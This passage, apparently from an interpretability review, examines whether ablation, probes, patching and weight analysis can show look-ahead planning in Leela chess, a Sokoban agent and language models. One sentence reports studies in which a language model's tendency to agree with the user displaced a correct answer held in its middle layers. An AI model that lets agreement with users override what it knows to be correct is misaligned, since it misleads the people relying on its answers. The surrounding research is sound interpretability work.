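The forgotten puzzles still showed signs of look-ahead. Patching gave the same pattern across the layers as in solved puzzles. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention block. Only one feed-forward block remains after that, and it processes each square separately, so a failure to pass information between squares can't explain those errors.

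Look-ahead may still be weaker in these puzzles than in solved ones. The value output, which shares the network's layers, estimated the player's chance of winning at 22% on average, compared with 63% in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues reply that the value output estimates the result of the moves the network would actually play, including its mistakes. This explanation is reasonable, but a weaker look-ahead signal would also lower the estimate.

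They suspected that a preference for safe moves was overriding the solution. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To test this, they used an older chess program's hand-written formulas for features such as king safety and threats. They calculated which change in the network's internal activity would make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats, averaged that change over ordinary positions, and added the average at layer 13. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

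Since the unaltered network fails every forgotten puzzle, that set can't show harm from steering. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 puzzles it had failed before and fail 129 it had solved. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than release solutions the network had already found. It makes the network play more boldly, which usually helps in puzzles because the right move is often a sacrifice. Steering in random directions helped much less, so the safety explanation is a good one, but the 71.7% probably includes some puzzles that bolder play alone would solve.

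An ablation could produce the same kind of failure. Suppose a component normally suppresses the safety preference. Ablating it would leave look-ahead intact but make the network reject sacrifices. The network's score would fall on the look-ahead puzzles, most of which involve sacrifices, and hardly change on quiet positions. Ablating the component would therefore have a larger effect than ablating its random controls and show a large specificity contrast, even though the component takes no part in look-ahead.

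Language models may have the same problem. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a correct answer could be read from the middle layers, but false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user displaced it in later layers.

### Measuring look-ahead after the ablation

To find out which of these things happened, the researcher has to measure look-ahead as well as the score:

1. In the intact network, train a probe to decode the future move. Record its accuracy, the move each layer prefers, and how far patching the third-move square lowers the log odds of the correct move.
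2. Ablate the target and run the same cases again.
3. Decode the future move from activity after the ablated component. If the old probe fails, train a new one on the ablated network, since the information may have survived in a different form.
4. Read the preferred move at each layer, to see whether the solution appears and where it disappears.
5. Patch the third-move square in the ablated network and check whether the choice still depends on it. In Sokoban, edit the planned route and see whether the agent follows the new one.
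6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with random ablations of the same size.

An ablation can't change anything earlier in the same forward pass, so it matters where the probe is placed. After an ablation in layer 12, a probe on layer 10 will decode the future move exactly as before. A probe is useful on the first-move square in layer 12 or later, where the information should have arrived.

The patching test also needs adjustment. Jenner and colleagues kept only altered boards on which the correct move's probability fell below 10%, but a damaged network may already put it below 10% on the original board. For the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues instead required the correct move's log odds to fall by at least 1.

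Neither decoding nor patching is enough alone. Probes can decode information the network doesn't use, and Cruz notes that patching can miss effects spread over several components. Reading a layer also has a weakness, because zeroing everything after that layer is itself an ablation. The random controls show how much these measurements change under damage of any kind.

| Future move after the ablation | Score | Most likely reading |
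|---|---|---|
| Still represented | Intact | Look-ahead doesn't need this component here, or others made up for it. Try a joint ablation. |
| Still represented | Lost | The ablation damaged something between look-ahead and the output, or a separate skill. |
| Lost | Intact | The network can solve these cases without this look-ahead, or the probe missed what remains. |
| Lost | Lost | The ablation probably removed look-ahead, if random controls spare it and easy cases survive. |

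When the future move survives but the score falls, steps 4 and 5 narrow down the cause. If patching the third-move square still changes the choice, the plan has some influence but something else outweighs it. If patching no longer has an effect, the plan has probably lost its connection to the output.

Suppose the hypothetical network still solves only 50% of its look-ahead puzzles after the ablation, but the probe is as accurate as before and the correct move ranks first at the second-to-last layer in 78% of them. The last layer must then replace the correct move with a wrong one in at least 28% of the puzzles. If it did so in only 3% before the ablation, the ablation mostly damaged the network's use of the solution rather than its search for it. The researcher should make this comparison puzzle by puzzle, because one ablation can remove the plan in some positions and leave it intact in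 others, where the network outputs a different move anyway.

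## Why a necessary component need not be one that plans

Suppose an ablation passes every test so far. The score falls on puzzles that need look-ahead and holds up on the others, random ablations do far less damage, and the future move disappears from the network's activity along with the score. It is tempting to conclude that the component does the planning. The argument goes like this:

1. Ablating component C removes the network's performance on cases that need look-ahead.
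2. So that performance depends on C.
3. So C performs the look-ahead.

The step from 1 to 2 is fairly safe if the replacement value was sensible, but it is a conclusion about the component, not about the information the researcher had in mind. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) examined a common experiment in which researchers find the direction in a network's activity from which a probe reads some quantity, ablate that direction, and take a large drop in the score as evidence that the network needed the quantity. In every case Jiang tested, a new probe trained after the ablation was as accurate as the original, because the information survived in other directions. The score can therefore fall while the network still represents the quantity. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a representation that the network needs. When Jiang removed the information more thoroughly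 and compared the results with random removals of the same size, most of the network's performance on the task turned out to depend on representations that had looked irrelevant.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2, because an ablation measures whether the network depends on C, whereas the conclusion is about what C computes. If a researcher blanks out the picture of the level, the Sokoban network can't plan a route, but the picture itself doesn't plan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of mismatch, between the quantity measured and the quantity the claim is about, as one of four ways in which interpretability research fails.

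### Other jobs a necessary component can have

The Sokoban network has parts that do several different jobs, and planning would suffer without any of them.

Some parts supply input. The network builds its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so it needs the channels that mark where the targets are. These channels also help stop a route from running past its target.

Other components serve as memory. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when two boxes must cross the same square at different times, long-term channels store the later push until the earlier one is done, and then a short-term channel takes over. Erasing the long-term channels could remove the second box's route even though the parts that worked it out were undamaged.

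A component may also keep activity within a workable range. The network fails the larger zig-zag levels because the planned route fades as it gets longer. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2, the largest zig-zag levels it could solve grew from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. On another, much larger level, multiplying the weights by 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop, and activity on other squares changed chaotically. A component that only set the strength of this activity would therefore be necessary for planning. Removing it would do the most harm on levels with long routes, so the removal could produce a convincing selective deficit even though the component represents no moves.

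Other necessary parts carry a finished plan to the output or suppress a rival response. In the Sokoban network, rival routes are suppressed by some of the kernels, which are small grids of weights used to compute a square's new value from the values around it. Choosing between routes is arguably part of planning. But the component imagined in the last section, which suppresses Leela's preference for safe moves, does not help find the sacrifices it allows Leela to play.

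### Ablating the gates of the Sokoban network

Each layer of the Sokoban network keeps two records of what it has computed, a cell state c and the hidden state h. At every tick it updates them using four gates, f, i, j and o:

c_new = f · c_old + i · j

h_new = o · tanh(c_new)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state to keep. The layer then adds the product of i and j, and o controls what passes into the hidden state. The function tanh squashes its input to between −1 and 1. The layer computes all four gates from the picture, its own previous hidden state and the hidden state of a neighbouring layer.

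Taufeeque and colleagues replaced each of these quantities with its mean, in all three layers at once, at the first of the three ticks before every action.

| Replaced with its mean | Fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Forget gate f | 2.66% |
| Cell state c | 21.28% |
| Gate i, gate j, gate o or hidden state h (each on its own) | 100% |

Engineers usually call the cell state the memory in this design, but Taufeeque and colleagues warn against inferring from the second row that the network needs little memory of its plan. Most of the information from earlier steps travels through the old hidden state, which still feeds the gates, so the ablation blocked only one of two routes. The path-channel ablation described earlier, which erased what those channels carried over between actions, did far more damage.

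The forget gate's small figure is misleading in another way, because the ablation was limited to the first tick. The same researchers found that this gate matters for building up the next action in the channels that hold it, and those channels become strongly active at the second tick. This timing may be why the ablation did so little harm.

The 100% figures look the most impressive but are the least informative. A network that solves no levels may have lost its plan, its reading of the level or its ability to turn a decision into a move, or it may be receiving activity so unusual that nothing works. Each of these would produce the same score. In terms of evidence, a result favours one explanation over another by the ratio

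P(result if C plans) / P(result if C does something else)

Ablating a component that everything else passes through can make total collapse almost certain, whether or not the component plans. The ratio of the two probabilities is then about 1, so observing a collapse hardly changes the odds that the component plans.

A collapse also makes the specificity contrast useless. If the intact network solves 95% of the easy levels and 80% of those that need look-ahead, and the damaged one solves none, the losses are 95 and 80 points, so the contrast is −15 points whatever the ablation destroyed. The researcher would learn more by moving the hidden state only part of the way towards its mean and seeing which levels the network fails first.

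### Channels that hold only the next action

In the Sokoban network, planned box pushes shape the player's planned movements. Four "grid next action" channels, one for each direction, then pick out the next move at the player's square, and four "pooled next action" channels spread it across the whole grid. The last layers read the action from these pooled channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues edited each group of channels on 10,000 moves to change the action the agent was about to take.

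| Channels edited | Agent took the new action | How far ahead they predict |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% | The next action only |
| Grid next action | 98.9% | The next action only |
| Box movement | 86.3% | About 10 steps (short-term) or up to 50 (long-term) |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | About 10 steps (short-term) or up to 50 (long-term) |

(The last figure is low partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not leave out the other moves.)

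The planning channels in this table have the least control over behaviour, so control is not a measure of planning. The next-action channels have the most control because they are closest to the output. A greedy agent that never looked beyond its next move would also need something like them to choose between up, down, left and right.

Ablating these channels completely should ruin performance on easy and hard levels alike, so a specificity contrast would usually reveal the mistake. The mistake would be harder to detect with a component that carries only the results of long plans to the output, because levels that need no long plan would never use it.

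### The radio and the microprocessor

Brain researchers have argued about this inference for decades. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory returns to an argument from his first paper. Removing a part such as a resistor from a radio may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the part was a howl suppressor. Removing it leaves a different machine, in which every remaining part works in new surroundings, and that machine produces the howl.

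An ablated network is a different system from the original. Suppose a Sokoban agent starts pushing boxes into corners after one of its components is ablated. That component's function may have been to prevent this, or the remaining components may behave abnormally without their usual input.

Sometimes the ablated part really is a suppressor. When Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the kernels linking the "box down" and "box right" channels, two competing routes for a box both stayed active instead of one suppressing the other. On its own, this result is open to Gregory's objection. The suppressor reading is convincing because the weights in these kernels are negative on average, so activity in one direction subtracts from activity in the other. The researchers could see this in the intact network.

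In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried lesions on an accurate simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

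Of the chip's 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference when disabled and 1,560 stopped all three games. At most 385 stopped one or two games, and some of these stopped only one. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong was dedicated to that game. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding two binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. A game fails if its program depends on the missing function.

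This example is a more serious problem than the radio example because the deficit is selective. Removing the supposed Donkey Kong transistor damages Donkey Kong more than removing most other single transistors does, and the comparison games still run. If removing another transistor stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation. Every test in the preceding sections would support the wrong conclusion.

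The equivalent in a chess network might be a head that copies information between distant squares. The network could use it to connect a future move to the present one in puzzles that need look-ahead, but rarely need it in quiet positions. Ablating the head would then selectively harm look-ahead, even though the head only copies information. The deficit may also depend on the choice of test cases. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the statistics of the inputs but kept the task the same, and found structurally different circuits carrying out the same computation. They call this "phantom specialisation".

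The comparison with a microprocessor has limits. A processor runs programs stored elsewhere, so its designers made its parts general, whereas a trained network has only its weights and could well devote some of them to one task. The processor also has little redundancy, since removing any one of 44% of its transistors stops it from working. Finally, starting a game is a crude test of behaviour. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. That is a good argument for testing networks on pairs of cases that differ only in whether they need look-ahead, like the blocked and open Sokoban levels.

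### Predicting the deficits in advance

A defender of lesion experiments can reply that the Donkey Kong theory is a bad theory, and that more lesion experiments would expose it. Suppose one researcher thinks that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, and another thinks that it belongs to a circuit that adds. They each predict which of ten new games will fail without it. The first predicts that none will, while the second reads the code and predicts that the games that add will fail. If the second researcher gets all ten right, the results count against the Donkey Kong theory. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

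This reply is correct but incomplete. Lesions are much better evidence when a theory predicts the whole pattern of deficits, including which abilities should survive, than when a researcher finds a deficit and then names the component after it. For instance, a theory of look-ahead might predict that the lesioned agent will fail the blocked Sokoban levels, solve the open and reversed ones, and do worse as the second box gets further away.

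But a correct prediction counts only against theories that predict something else. On a chip, for example, a wire carries the adder's result to the other parts. The same games need both the adder and the wire, so removing either one stops the same games, and testing more games won't distinguish them. Similarly, removing a component that works out a route will cause failures on the same levels as removing one that only passes the route on, if neither has a substitute or another job. Correctly predicted deficits can narrow the possibilities to a chain of components that work together, and perhaps show that the chain as a whole serves look-ahead. Finding which component computes the route requires examining the inputs and outputs of each one.

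### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers sometimes try to strengthen the case by showing that a component is sufficient as well as necessary, usually through activation patching. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that necessity and sufficiency are generally unrelated. The effect of an ablation depends on what the component contributes on the current input, while the effect of a patch depends on how that contribution differs between two inputs. Neither effect limits the other without further assumptions.

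The paper shows that each component in a group can be sufficient while none is necessary. As an invented example, suppose a language model adds up the contributions of two components and writes "a" when the total is negative and "an" when it is positive.

| Intervention | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total | Article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | a |
| Ablate component 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | a |
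| Patch component 1 from a prompt that calls for "an" | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | an |

Components 1 and 2 each look dispensable when ablated but decisive when patched. Their effects add up, so neither is a backup that switches on when the other fails.

Showing that a component is both necessary and sufficient for an agent's behavior wouldn't establish that the component plans. Editing the Sokoban agent's pooled next-action channels is enough to redirect it almost every time, and the agent presumably can't choose a sensible action without them. But these channels contain only the next move.

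### Necessary for this network or for the task

A component can also be necessary in one trained network even though the task doesn't require it. Training a new network without the component tests whether the task requires it.

In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) studied networks that label each position in a long sequence, such as a stretch of DNA. These networks contain blocks that combine each position with its neighbours, and additional blocks let them take in a wider span. Tian compared ablating the additional blocks from a trained network with retraining the network without them. Ablation made the blocks look 8.3 times as important as retraining did on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as important on real human genomes.

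The reason was that information had a second path through the network. Some normalization layers rescale activity using averages over the entire sequence, which gives every position a summary of the whole. The ablated blocks contained such layers, so removing the blocks cut part of this path. A network trained without the blocks got the same information through its remaining normalization layers. In one artificial task, a network whose blocks reached only nine positions scored 96.7%. The best possible score should be about 54.8% using nine positions alone, and is 97.6% using the whole sequence.

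If Tian's explanation is right, the gap should nearly disappear when the normalization treats each position separately, and it did. Tian also predicted two cases in which the second path should make no difference and found no effect in either, which makes the ablation stronger evidence.

An attention head that Leela uses to look ahead could also prove unnecessary if the network were retrained without it. A network trained without L12H12, for example, might send information about future moves through another head, or learn to solve the puzzles by recognising more patterns. Neither outcome would show that the existing network doesn't use L12H12 to look ahead. Retraining tests what chess requires, so ablation is the right experiment for finding out what this network does.

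Taufeeque and colleagues have some evidence on the second question from Sokoban. Using an automatic method that agreed only moderately well with their hand-made labels, they found between 28 and 38 channels for planned movements or the next action in each of five separately trained networks. All five had short-term and long-term channels and kernels that extend routes. So this design, trained in this way, seems to learn planning reliably. This doesn't show that Sokoban requires planning of this kind, and they note that networks of other designs may learn something different.

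### When several algorithms fit the same evidence

An ablation provides too little evidence about what a component computes. More interventions should help, but recent work suggests that even a complete set may fit more than one explanation.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

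The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 ways of reading its neurons as logical steps that fit its activity. The researchers then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched each one under intervention. A part matched only if swapping in its activity from another input always produced the output the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total.

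Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. It's hard to say which effect would dominate in a network like Leela, which is much larger but also has far more to learn.

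What counts as a match also makes a big difference. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the researcher may use an arbitrarily complicated translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. The researchers used such translations to get over 80% agreement under intervention even in networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so the agreement must have come from the translation. A useful control for any claim to have found a planning algorithm is therefore to try the same matching procedure on an untrained copy of the network.

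Researchers have already disagreed in this way about a real finding. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that small networks learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list) by representing each one as a matrix. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for lists of five and six items and came to completely different conclusions. In their account, the neurons sort permutations into classes, for example by which item ends up in a given position. They write that even in this setup it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident about one's conclusions.

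A third study, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), found that both accounts had missed much of the networks' internal structure, and combined them into a fuller one. It tested the new account by using it to prove how well the networks must perform. The proofs succeeded for many networks, and many of the networks for which they failed turned out not to fit the account. Such disagreements therefore sometimes come from incomplete explanations, and researchers can make progress on them.

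Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if each predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. That is true for some purposes. For example, an engineer can make a Sokoban agent take another route by editing the path channels, without knowing how the network fills them. But the claim that a network looks ahead is about which algorithm it runs. If "follow the line of moves" and "recognise the pattern that usually wins" both fit every intervention so far, that claim remains unproved, even if the component is necessary.

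## Finding out what the component computes

If ablating a component ruins a network's play on puzzles that need look-ahead but not on other puzzles, the component might compute the future moves. It might also store them, pass them on, or keep their signal strong enough for the network to use. Four further kinds of test help to separate these possibilities, and each provides evidence that the earlier ones can't. A researcher can read the future moves from the component's activity, change the moves represented there and predict the new behaviour, trace how they affect the network's output, and work out from the weights how the network finds them.

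### Reading the future move

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the landing square of the third move in Leela's puzzles. The probe gives every square y a score that depends on Leela's activity at y and at the first-move square:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first)

Here h is the list of 768 numbers that Leela stores for a square, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. The researchers got the idea from the attention head L12H12, which compares squares in the same way. A second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece moves from.

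The first probe was most accurate on activity from just after layer 12, where it identified the right square in 92% of puzzles. Random guessing would be right in under 2%. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%, which is roughly what it can compute from a scrambled version of the board. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore depends on what Leela learned in training, not on the probe's own computation.

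This baseline is fairly weak, though. A trained network also represents many facts about the current board that a random one doesn't, such as which pieces are undefended, and the probe might infer the third move from those. A stricter baseline would be a trained network that probably looks ahead very little, such as the small one that Jenner and colleagues used to select their puzzles.

Sokoban provides better evidence that the network works out the plan. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a network of the DRC design to predict which way the player will next push a box off each square. They then made the player stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels. The predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks of computation. The level doesn't change while the player waits, so the improvement must come from the network's processing.

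A plan that a probe can read may still have no influence on behaviour. Hanna and Ameisen showed this with short children's stories. They gave language models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe that read only the activity at the last word of the prompt could predict which of the four most common animals would appear. For the best models, it scored about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activity at that word, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept the original one.

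This is probably because the first sentence contains clues to the animal. The probe can pick up traces of those clues at the last word, while the model goes back to the first sentence itself when it chooses.

If a probe can read the future move from a component, the component is less likely to be only regulating the strength of other activity. But the network may not use that information, and ablating the component may do harm by removing something else it carries.

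### Changing the plan and predicting the new action

Almost any damage can lower a score, so correctly predicting that an ablation will do harm is only modest evidence of what the component computes. Damage is much less likely to produce one particular new action, so if a researcher edits the plan and the network carries out the edited version, general damage is a poor explanation.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they edited their Sokoban network's channels, as described in the last section. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's next action on 86.3% of moves, and editing the agent-movement channels changed it on 53.2%. The researchers suggest that pushes lowered the second figure. If so, it should rise sharply on moves without a push, which would be easy to check.

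Taufeeque and colleagues also compared these edits with edits along the directions that earlier probes had found. Edits along the probes' directions worked on 82.5% of moves for boxes but only 20.7% for the agent. They think the probes had given weight to channels that correlate with future moves but don't cause them, so part of each edit went to those channels. An accurate probe can therefore still give a direction that is partly wrong for editing.

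These edits targeted only the next action, so they can't distinguish a plan from a simple command. The channels that hold only the next action scored higher than any path channel. Bush and colleagues used a longer test, in which the agent had to follow a whole route.

In some of their two-route levels, the player could walk to the boxes by either route. In others, three boxes stood next to their targets and the player could push the fourth along either route. Left alone, the network took the short one. The researchers used the vectors that their probes had learned for "never" and for each direction, and made two changes:

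- On the squares of the short route, they added the vector for "never" at every step, so that the network would represent those squares as unused.
- On one square at the start of the long route, they added the vector for the right direction, and stopped once the player had made that move.

They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

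| Layer edited | Long walk, trained probes | Long walk, random probes | Long push, trained probes | Long push, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

(The ± figures are standard deviations across five random probes.)

The box-pushing result in layer 3 is better evidence than the walking results, even though its success rate is lower. Its five random probes had a mean success rate of 4.1%, so none of them can have succeeded in more than about 20% of levels, compared with 80.6% for the trained probes. The walking controls vary much more. In layer 3, the five random vectors had a mean success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have sent the player the long way in more than 60% of levels. Perhaps any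 strong disturbance on the short route is enough to make the player avoid it.

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, they edited only the first square of the long route, and the network's plan soon ran along that route. The network seems to have filled in the rest, so the edited activity is unlikely to be only a command for the next move.

The test does not show whether the edited component computes the route or only stores a route that other components computed, because editing the component would redirect the agent in either case.

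### Tracing the path from the noun to the article

Setting a language model's features for "accountant" to zero makes "an" less likely. The features might activate later features that promote "an", or they might promote "an" directly because their contribution to the output happens to resemble the model's vector for that word. In the second case, this resemblance and a general tendency to write some article at that point would be enough to produce "an", without a further step that turns the expected noun into the right article.

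Hanna and Ameisen separated the two by changing the noun features while freezing all the model's other features at their normal values. This leaves only the noun features' direct influence on the output. Suppose, as an invented example, that boosting the noun features normally raises the log odds of "an" by 3, but by only 0.5 when the other features are frozen. Most of the effect must then depend on how later features respond.

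Zeroing the noun features did less harm when the other features were frozen. Under the same freeze, multiplying the noun features by five lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it, but the same boost had greatly helped on "an" prompts when later features could respond. When the researchers boosted the noun features while the models continued unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. Both results are evidence against a purely direct effect.

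The balance can differ between tasks. For Chinese measure words, the frozen version of the experiment had about half the effect of the full one. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for the noun partly promotes the measure word too.

The path test therefore rules out the possibility that the "accountant" features are just mislabeled "an" features. But the model may still treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case choosing "an" would be starting to write that word rather than preparing for it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the single-word idea is much less plausible. Their reply is reasonable, but the two tasks may not work the same way.

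### What should count as planning in a language model

Researchers have used different criteria for planning, and the same model could pass one set and fail another.

| Study | Intervention | Required effect on the later word | Required effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Remove or boost features | The features cause the model to write it | The features cause words that prepare for it |
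| Nainani and colleagues | Subtract features | It disappears | The next word and at least one other change |
| Ma and Rui | Swap in activity from another prompt | It fits the other prompt's rhyme | None |

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, call a feature a planning feature if it promotes a particular future word and subtracting it has the effects in the table. They call the behaviour improvisation if the feature matters only immediately before the model writes the word. They withhold judgement when the word already appears in the prompt or when the intervention produces nonsense.

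One of their cases is a Python program that sorts pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as 1. When Google's small model Gemma-2-2B was about to write a comma, features already promoted the "1" that it would write eight tokens later. After the researchers subtracted these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. Of 60 programming tasks the model could solve, the procedure classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unclassified. Gemma improvised on a rhyme for which Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

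These criteria have the same weakness as ablation, because they require only that the output change. In a program, one wrong symbol can alter everything after it, so a strong enough disturbance could meet all three. Subtracting random features of the same strength would be a useful control. Another result is harder to attribute to damage. The version of the model without instruction training wrote a wrong formula, and its features promoted both a "2" from the correct formula and a minus sign from the wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

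Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models on rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "fright", a model should end the second line with a word like "night". A probe could predict the rhyme from activity at the line break, especially in larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a version of the line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear" instead.

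Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Replacing its activity there in the best single layer produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, and replacing it in all layers produced the new rhyme 67% of the time. In every other model, replacing the activity in all layers produced the new rhyme no more than 7% of the time. Most of these models changed their rhyme when the researchers replaced the activity at "fright" instead. A successful probe at the line break therefore did not reliably show that a model used the information the probe detected.

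Ma and Rui then traced the path in Gemma. They replaced the activity at the rhyme word alone, recorded what five attention heads then sent to the line break, and inserted only those five outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about nine tenths of the 63%. Random heads never produced it, nor did control heads chosen because they attend to the comma. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast with the controls is clear.

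This shows how Gemma carries the rhyme forward, but not whether the rhyme affects the words leading up to it. The difference matters because those words can change without helping the model reach the rhyme, as Hanna and Ameisen's own couplet experiment shows. They suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The larger Qwen-3 models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the earlier words in the line changed too. The researchers then removed the last word and had the models finish either the original line or the changed one, with the steering still on. The models found the new rhyme about equally often in both.

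A result like this could satisfy a rule that the earlier words must change, but it fails Hanna and Ameisen's rule that they must suit the later word. The stricter rule is better for studying look-ahead because damage can easily change the earlier words but is unlikely to make them fit a rhyme the model hasn't yet written.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

The most informative test is to work out the algorithm from the network's weights. Taufeeque and colleagues did much of this for their Sokoban network. Once they knew which channels held the routes, they could examine the kernels that connect those channels.

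Imagine a straight corridor of squares numbered 1 to 6, with a box on square 1 and its target on square 6. To solve this, the player must push the box right from each of squares 1 to 5, so the finished plan has high activity on those squares in a "box right" channel. The network builds it as follows:

1. Kernels that read the picture of the level activate a few squares next to the box and the target.
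2. Forward kernels copy activity from each square to the next one along, from 1 to 2 to 3. Backward kernels start at the target's end and copy it from 5 to 4 to 3. When the two segments meet, the route is complete.
3. Negative values at the target and at walls stop the segments from running on too far.
4. If a segment reaches a dead end, the negative value there spreads back along it through the same kernels. This weakens the segment until another route can replace it.

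Other kernels pass activity between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn. Their weights are smaller, so a route continues straight where possible. If two complete routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The copying kernels encode the game's rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. A component that only stored or relayed a finished route would not need this rule. The weights are therefore evidence against both of these explanations, which ablating the component, probing it and editing the plan do not rule out.

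If the account is right and negative values at walls cause the pruning, making those values positive should prevent it. Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on one large level, and the network planned a route through a wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive kept the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as choosing between routes.

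This account also predicts that the network will choose whichever of two routes has segments that meet first. That would explain why it normally picks the shorter route, whose segments usually meet first. To test this, the researchers gave the network two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and one 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer one had three squares to go and the shorter still had two, it chose the shorter. A network that compared total lengths would have chosen the shorter route both times.

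The best-known prediction is that if long routes fade because the kernels are too weak, stronger kernels should help even on a level of 40 by 40 squares, where the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. According to the paper's main text, multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 let the agent solve such a level. The appendix gives the successful factor as 1.2 and reports that 1.4 produced the loop mentioned in the last section. The appendix is more detailed, so 1.2 is probably right.

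Strengthening the kernels let the network solve a level it had failed, which damage would be very unlikely to do. But the researchers strengthened all the kernels that update the hidden state, and strengthening only those of the path channels worked less well. The result is therefore stronger evidence that long plans fade than that the extension kernels alone carry them.

Taufeeque and colleagues don't know how the network decides to leave one box and work on another. Moving the player by a single square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The network may therefore use other rules of thumb alongside the algorithm they describe.

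### What is still missing for Leela

There is no comparable description of Leela. Jenner and colleagues list this first among the limitations of their work. They did not establish how Leela generates a candidate third move, represents the board after the first two moves, evaluates the outcome, or uses that evaluation to change the score of the first move.

These steps are harder to find in Leela than in the Sokoban network. A Sokoban kernel has fixed weights that a researcher can inspect directly, whereas Leela's attention entries change with every position. A component called smolgen also adjusts these entries using the entire board, which makes it difficult to trace why a head links two particular squares. Cruz found that Leela uses similar mechanisms for moves at different distances, which suggests that one description might cover several steps. However, Cruz also found that Leela's look-ahead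 varies greatly with the position.

Researchers should also run a stronger version of the plan-changing test on Leela. Cruz came close by disturbing the squares of one line of play and finding that Leela often switched to another. When Jenner and colleagues patched the third-move square, they measured only how much less likely the original winning move became. Researchers could also record which move replaced it. If the third-move square holds a line of play that Leela calculated, inserting activity that represents a different follow-up should favour the first move that this follow-up makes good. Researchers could predict that move for each puzzle before running the network, then compare the results with those of patches from other squares.

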